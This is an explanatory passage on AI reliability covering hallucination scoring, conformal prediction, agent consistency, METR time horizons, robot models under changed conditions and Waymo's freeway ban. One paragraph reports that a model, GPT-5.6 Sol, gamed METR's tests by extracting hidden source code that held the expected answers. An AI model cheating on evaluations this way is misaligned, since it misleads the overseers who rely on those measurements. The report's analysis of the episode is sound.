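In these tests, "unfamiliar" means outside a list of classes, so landscapes can count as unfamiliar even though CLIP was almost certainly trained on many of them. A general-purpose assistant has no such list. Its training data is vast and usually secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes a particular invoice format. Even someone with access would have to decide how similar a training example must be to make an input familiar. And a question in an ordinary form can require a fact the model never learned, such as a little-known person's birthday.

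A single familiarity score cannot distinguish a change of style from a change of content, and the multimodal benchmark by Dong and colleagues shows how the two can conflict. Models learned to recognise actions by two of three groups (humans, animals and cartoons), then had to tell videos of the third group from kitchen videos, which counted as out-of-distribution. All nine training methods did better than chance when the third group was humans or animals, but worse than chance when it was cartoons, with AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.46. In the cartoon case, the models tended to treat the kitchen videos as more familiar, probably because the cartoons showed familiar actions in a new style, while the kitchen videos showed new actions in realistic footage.

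Dong and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on the known actions. One method, CMRF, came last here but second at detecting kitchen videos. Its AUROC on the known actions was 0.790, compared with 0.826 for the best method. They conclude that skill at detecting unfamiliar inputs does not predict good calibration on the known classes, though AUROC measures discrimination rather than calibration.

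The evidence for this depends heavily on one method, CMRF. The rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.38 across all nine methods but 0.79 without CMRF. SimMMDG also came first on both tests. The models were small trained networks, so the result may not carry over to foundation models, but it is still a good reason to test both abilities.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads models to make up facts even if the training text contains no errors. Their main result links writing true statements to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones:

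error rate ≥ 2 · (error rate at telling true from false) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For a birthday missing from the training data, a model can only guess which date is true, so its error rate at telling true from false is close to ½. Only one date is right and 364 are wrong, so V/E is tiny. If δ is also small, nearly all the birthdays the model gives in such cases will be wrong. The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its output would no longer match the statistics of its training text, and δ would be large.

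Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but common benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. In their 2026 paper, they compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

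| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in the first test but gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right more often (21.8% against 20.2%) when both models were instructed to always make their best guess. It therefore scored lower in the first test because it declined to answer more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

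### A penalty for wrong answers

A grader can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p · 1 − (1 − p) · L

Declining earns zero, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set this break-even point at t, the grader solves t = L/(1 + L), which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

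In this test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero. They would have done better by never answering, so they were overconfident.

The scoring rule also affects whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. In one test, each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% when the prompt gave no scoring rule, but raised its average score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the prompt stated a penalty of 1.

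A model that declines to answer more often may not be using the stated threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the threshold t set to 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have gone up.

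Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Giving these small models a good estimate of their accuracy was therefore not enough to make them follow the threshold.

Training can change how often a model declines to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

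### Knowledge tests in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, and a model does better to answer when it is more than 50% confident. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still scored 67 on the harder version, so the best models improved a great deal in about a year.

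Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have been wrong on about 12% and have declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, a percentage that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was lower than Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2's lead therefore comes mainly from answering more questions correctly, not from declining those it would get wrong. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about 79 − 9 · 12 = −29, although Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the prompt stated that penalty.

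A low hallucination rate is not enough either, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Newer models do not always decline more questions than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering without sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

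### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. For the program that recognises car models, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled photographs that the program did not train on, and record 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer for each one.
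2. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For each new photograph, list every car model whose value is at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2.

If the program gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.70 for a Fiat, 0.25 for a Renault and 0.05 for a Ford, the set contains the Fiat and the Renault. A set with several answers is a sign of doubt, and the developer could have the program refer such photographs to a person.

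The guarantee requires the new photograph and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new photograph's value is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With n photographs and a permitted error rate α, the developer takes the value in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

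P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

A poor model can meet this guarantee by returning large sets, so the guarantee does not make a model more informative. The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 92% of daytime photographs and 52% of night ones. If 95% of photographs are taken in daytime, the overall figure is 90%. In the car park, where half are taken at night, it falls to 72%. The guarantee does not apply there because the new photographs are not exchangeable with the old ones.

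Other confidence thresholds have the same weakness. Moon adjusted the models' confidence using questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and used software to determine when to answer. On PopQA, whose questions range from popular subjects to obscure ones, this method did worse at t = 0.75 than giving the models the option to reply "I abstain".

If only the mixture of inputs has changed, and the developer knows the ratio P(x)/Q(x), they can restore the guarantee by weighting the old photographs by it. This is the same ratio used to correct training data. If the relation between inputs and answers has changed, the developer needs new labelled examples.

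## How dependable are agents when a task is repeated or slightly changed?

An airline's AI customer-service agent may get the same refund request hundreds of times a week, in slightly different words. If it refunds one customer and refuses another in the same situation, the second has good reason to complain, even if the agent handles most requests correctly. The airline therefore needs to know how consistently the agent gets the same task right, but most benchmarks report only an average from a single run.

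### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Researchers use two measures for k tries:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance of at least one success.
- pass^k = pᵏ is the chance that every try succeeds.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
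| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 92% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits tasks where a checker can pick out the right attempt, such as a proof in Lean. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the better measure for refunds because every attempt affects a customer. To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight tries, an agent needs a success rate of 98.7% per try.

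These formulas apply to one task at a time, so an average success rate over many tasks isn't enough to calculate either measure. If an agent always completes 90% of its tasks and always fails the rest, both measures are 90% for any k. If it has a 90% chance of completing each task on any attempt, pass^8 is 43%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally runs each of its software tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 was therefore about 33%. With a 50% chance of success on every task, its pass^6 would have been only 1.6%. But six successes in six runs don't prove that a task is safe to hand over, since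 an agent with a success rate of 89% gets that result about half the time.

### Repeated visual questions

*ZeroBench* is a set of 100 difficult questions about images. One asks for the total cost of ordering every item once from a menu shown at an awkward angle. Its makers kept only questions that no leading model of the time could answer, and all 20 models tested at its release in 2025 scored 0% on their first attempts.

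ZeroBench also tested models five times on each question, with some randomness in their choice of words. According to the benchmark's own page, the best model got 7 of the 100 questions right at least once, and most models got between one and three. No model got any question right all five times. A year later, the best scores were 19% for answering correctly at least once in five attempts and 6% for answering correctly all five times. If one model achieved both scores, it got 13 questions right in some attempts but not all.

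Most of the failures came from miscounting objects or misreading details. The menu has at least 23 items, and a model that reads each price correctly 97% of the time has about a 50% chance of reading all 23 correctly, if its errors are independent. The results cover 46 models but end in early 2026, so they don't include the models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

### When a task has many steps

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes many steps in a row. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one error ruins the task, the agent completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

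An agent can beat this figure if it notices its errors and repairs them. Suppose it notices a share d of its errors and tries those steps once more. The success rate per step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) · d · p

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and notices 80% of its errors (d = 0.8), its effective success rate per step (q) is 0.988, and it completes 20 steps 79% of the time. If it noticed every error, it would complete them 95% of the time. A programming agent has many chances to notice errors because it can run its code and read the error messages. Some errors give no such signal, and others, such as a payment to the wrong person, may be impossible to undo. Errors can also cause further errors, as when an agent misreads a database layout and then builds ten queries on the mistake. The true success rate could then be lower than this calculation suggests.

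### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures how success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

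P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

where t is the human time, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%. It is a prediction for a task chosen at random from those of that length, so it doesn't mean that the model succeeds in 80% of its runs on each one.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% ranges in brackets.

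| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

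Models can rank differently on the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the ranges overlap.

If agents made fatal errors at a constant rate, as in the chain of steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the table, it is between a tenth and a quarter. Repairing a fixed share of errors would lengthen both horizons by the same factor, so it can't explain the wider gap. A more likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as GPT-5's results showed.

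People who want to leave an agent unsupervised may need a success rate far above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve gives a rough 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and three and a half minutes for the early Mythos Preview.

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.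 If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as in the table, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours.

The longest time-horizon estimates are also the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. As models completed more of the tasks, the results became more sensitive to how they were analyzed. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

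The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to estimate precisely, because the success rate hardly changes there.

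An agent's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

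Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check. The November tests added some that depend on judgment, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how dependable a model is at such work.

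### Twelve measures of reliability

A time horizon depends only on whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how an agent behaves during a task and how much harm it does when it fails. They divided their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
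| Consistency | Choice of actions | How often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed field names or formats, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
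| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence in successful and failed attempts (AUROC) |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated airline customers and changes their bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

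Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further tests, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, and the researchers' software made tools fail with 20% probability or changed the names and formats of data. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence, and a language model checked the agent's actions for violations.

### What the consistency formula rewards

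For outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of successful runs on each task and average this quantity over all tasks:

C = (2p − 1)²

It equals 1 minus the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), divided by the largest possible variance, 0.25. With five runs, only three values are possible:

| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

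An agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. The measure is designed this way because an owner can plan around predictable failures, but it means that a more accurate agent can get a lower consistency score. Suppose a weak agent always completes three tasks out of ten and always fails the other seven. Its accuracy is 30% and its consistency is 1. A stronger agent also completes the first three every time, and completes each of the other seven in four runs out of five. Its accuracy is 86%, but its consistency is 0.55.

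A score above zero also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is at all consistent. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task would get an average score of 0.2 over five runs by chance alone.

### Results for 15 models

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

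*Consistency* changed little. Agents that could complete a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose similar types of actions each time but in a different order, and the number of tokens they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. The formula may also help explain the result, since a small model that always fails the hard tasks gets a perfect consistency score on them.

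Some of the variation may come from the models' settings. To reduce randomness, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how freely a model chooses among likely tokens, to zero. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, so those models ran with their usual randomness. This may have made some newer models look less consistent than older ones, although reasoning models were still more reliable overall. Even at a temperature of zero, runs can differ because rounding in the model's calculations varies slightly with how busy the server is.

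*Robustness* depended on what changed. Most models did nearly as well as usual when tools failed or data formats changed, which is evidence that agents can recover from some problems. If a task needs ten tool calls and each has a 20% chance of failing, only 11% of runs will avoid a failure, so an agent that gave up at the first failure would lose most of its accuracy.

Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than faults or format changes did, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. The latest models generally improved only modestly. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so a few may have changed the meaning of a task. The researchers capped the robustness scores at 1, so chance could push a score below 1 but not above it. The sensitivity to wording is probably still real, because the scores for faults and formats had the same cap and stayed close to 1.

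*Predictability* partly improved. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates more closely, especially among Claude models. Newer models also got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. An owner could therefore trust a newer model's average confidence more, but wouldn't know much better which of its results to check.

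Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look overconfident, because it may assign high confidence to a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong. Nearly all the agents had better predictability scores on the 26 corrected τ-bench tasks than on the full 50, but their consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

*Safety* also improved. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as checking a customer's identity or refusing unauthorized changes. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high) and subtracting the result from 1. An agent with medium-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.98, as does one with high-severity violations in 2%. They leave safety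 out of the overall score because good results elsewhere could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so the number of high-severity violations is worth reporting separately.

With only 26 tasks, small differences on τ-bench mean little. If an agent fails one run of a task it used to complete every time, its average consistency falls by 0.025. The study also used only one set of agent software for each benchmark, and other software could give different results. All the models came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results don't show whether the large gains of late 2026 made agents more consistent.

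### Does reliability come with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability is not enough to make agents consistent. A model that always succeeded would also be consistent, but they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder ones.

METR's figures give the objection some support. According to the fitted curves, the chance of completing a task that takes a person about three hours rose from 59% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 80% with the early Mythos Preview five months later. A more capable model is therefore more dependable on a task of a given length. This is compatible with the small gains in consistency, because METR counts every failure against a model, while a model that always fails gets the top score under the consistency formula. A model that goes from always failing a task to completing it four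 times in five improves on METR's measure but becomes less consistent.

More capable agents may not fail less often in practice, because people tend to give them longer tasks. Someone who always chose tasks at the 80% horizon, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, would still see one in five fail as the horizon grew.

Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would have little use, and an agent that can try different routes may cope better with an obstacle. Training for consistency could also discourage a model from exploring new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weight of each measure or leave it out. This works well for consistency in the order of actions, which matters for an audit but not for most other purposes. But it weakens the case for a single reliability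 score, because two companies with different needs could reasonably rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### How unfamiliar were the test conditions?

The study's robustness scores are limited evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar conditions, because its changes to the environment kept the meaning of the data the same. For example, a database might return the date "2025-01-15" as "Jan 15, 2025", or list an airline before a price instead of after it. Foundation models have seen both date formats many times, so this is hardly a distribution shift. When most models score close to the maximum, the test is also too easy to show which of them would cope with a larger change.

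Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of real work, and that they tested only some of the changes agents face. They recommend benchmarks that can generate variants of a task, with renamed fields, new software versions or a different rate of faults. They also propose rerunning the same tests at regular intervals to see whether an agent becomes less reliable as the world changes.

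The database task in Continual Learning Bench comes closer to an unfamiliar situation. After the database was migrated, an old query still ran without an error but returned outdated prices, so an agent that retries failed calls would get no warning. If the agent ran the query five times, it would get the same wrong price each time and score 1 by the formula for outcome consistency.

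## What happens when models act in live and physical settings they were not prepared for?

A robot's movements change what its camera sees next, whereas an agent's database queries leave the data unchanged. If a movement is slightly wrong, the next image differs slightly from those in the training data. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

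### How small errors grow

Most robot models learn largely by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the movement the person chose for each camera image. Skilled people seldom make mistakes such as knocking over a cup, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it stays in situations like those in the recordings, and that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. A 10-step task will then contain 0.53 wrong steps on average, and a 100-step task will contain 37. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

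Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind in 2010:

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + ε · T²

T is the number of steps, the penalty for each step is at most 1, and ε is how often the model departs from the expert in situations the expert reaches. If each action had no effect on the next input, the last term would be only ε · T. The square is a worst case, because a real robot can often correct a small error. In 2011, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in which the model acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those examples are added to the training data. The model then trains on its own mistakes, as it does with on-policy data in reinforcement learning.

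### From camera picture to movement

A vision-language-action model is a multimodal model that outputs movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first Gemini Robotics model as Gemini 2.0 with physical action added as a new output. An image encoder turns the camera pictures into tokens. The model takes in these tokens with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and often the current position of the robot's joints. For a simple arm, the output may be seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

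OpenVLA, the robot model from the experiments on reinforcement learning, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and treats each step as a token. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way at a time, one step is about 0.4 millimetres. Other models start from random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a smooth path. Many produce a chunk of several movements at once. This makes the robot faster and gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes, but the robot doesn't respond to new pictures until the chunk ends.

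### Moving the camera and rewording the command

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the standard test, the scenes closely resemble the training demonstrations. OpenVLA completes 76.5% of the tasks and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completes 97.1%, according to OpenVLA-OFT's developers. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% "largely reflect rote memorization" of the training examples.

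*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested the same models after changing the conditions in seven ways. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
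| Arrangement of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes together | 15.6 | 69.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost 27.5 points and OpenVLA lost 60.9, so the model that was better at the standard tasks also kept more of its success. A model that had only memorised movements would score below OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%, unless most of the changes were too small to matter. But changing the robot's starting position is the test most like the drift in the 100-step example, because the arm then starts where no demonstration did. A model that completes 32% of tasks after this change will probably also have trouble recovering from its own errors.

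The fairly good score for reworded instructions could mean that the model understands them or that it ignores them, since a change in wording wouldn't affect a model that ignores its instructions. LIBERO's four groups of tasks help to separate these explanations. In one group, the objects differ from task to task, so the scene may reveal what to do, and OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of these tasks with reworded instructions. In another, the scene is always the same and only the goal differs, so the model needs the instruction to identify the task, and it completed 53.2%. This is the same kind of shortcut as the grassy background, with the model relying on the scene instead of the instruction. A more direct test would be to give the model the instruction for a different task in the same scene.

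Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that completes 98.2% of the standard tasks and 87.8% of the changed ones. It completes 96.2% from unfamiliar starting positions but does less well with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene. Its failure rate still rises almost sevenfold when conditions change, from 1.8% to 12.2%, which matters more to an owner than the 10-point drop in completed tasks might suggest.

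These comparisons depend on testing a model in the same way before and after the change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) therefore measures each model against its own score in unchanged conditions, using the same software for both runs.

### A car factory

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. Its best-known result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

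Although a factory is a demanding place to work, the task was narrow and the developers knew the setting beforehand. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, as saying that a few weeks of additional training improved performance markedly and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. The trial is good evidence that a foundation model can become dependable at one job with some preparation, but weak evidence of how it would do at jobs nobody has prepared it for.

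The companies did not disclose the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25, its true success rate could be from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95–97%. The meaning of the 96% rate also depends on what counts as one success. If it is the rate for a single bracket and a container holds ten, only about two containers in three would have every bracket right.

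### A simulated humanoid

General-purpose language models can now control robots, usually by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout. Task details also changed, such as the melody to play on a toy piano.

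GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing the toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In every attempt, every model also walked to its goal without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and on the other six it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. Those six include loading laundry and dishes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

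The scenes were more varied than the factory, but the tasks were known in advance, and a simulator leaves out some of the difficulties of real objects. Scores on real robots have been lower so far. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for two-armed robots, each repeated 30 times. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

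Robot models are improving quickly across the field. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks. The share of their tasks that the best model could complete in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. The best model still falls short of that reliability on more than half of the tasks.

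How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how developers connect the two. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a purpose-trained controller. Feedback and memory also help, as they did in the ARC games. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which researchers removed the signal that shows the model how far a movement missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. In another part of the test, the full system put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it lifted the block and then repeated the same failed placement. The sample is tiny, but repeated mistakes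 are to be expected when a model has no record of what it has tried.

### Waymo in November 2026

Driverless cars operate in conditions that nobody can set in advance. In the second week of November, three of Waymo's cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

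Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, but these had not been enough. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

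Waymo's own analyses have found that, on average, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Both findings can be true because closures make up a very small part of all driving. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 80% fewer. Over 250 million miles, people would have 1,000 injury crashes and the cars would have 200. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs through or past a freeway closure, and that the cars are 20 times as likely as people to injure someone there. In those 25,000 miles, the cars would have about two injury crashes and people would have 0.1. Two crashes out of 200 would hardly affect the average, even though the cars would be far more dangerous than people where road workers are on foot. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone also adds nothing to the crash count.

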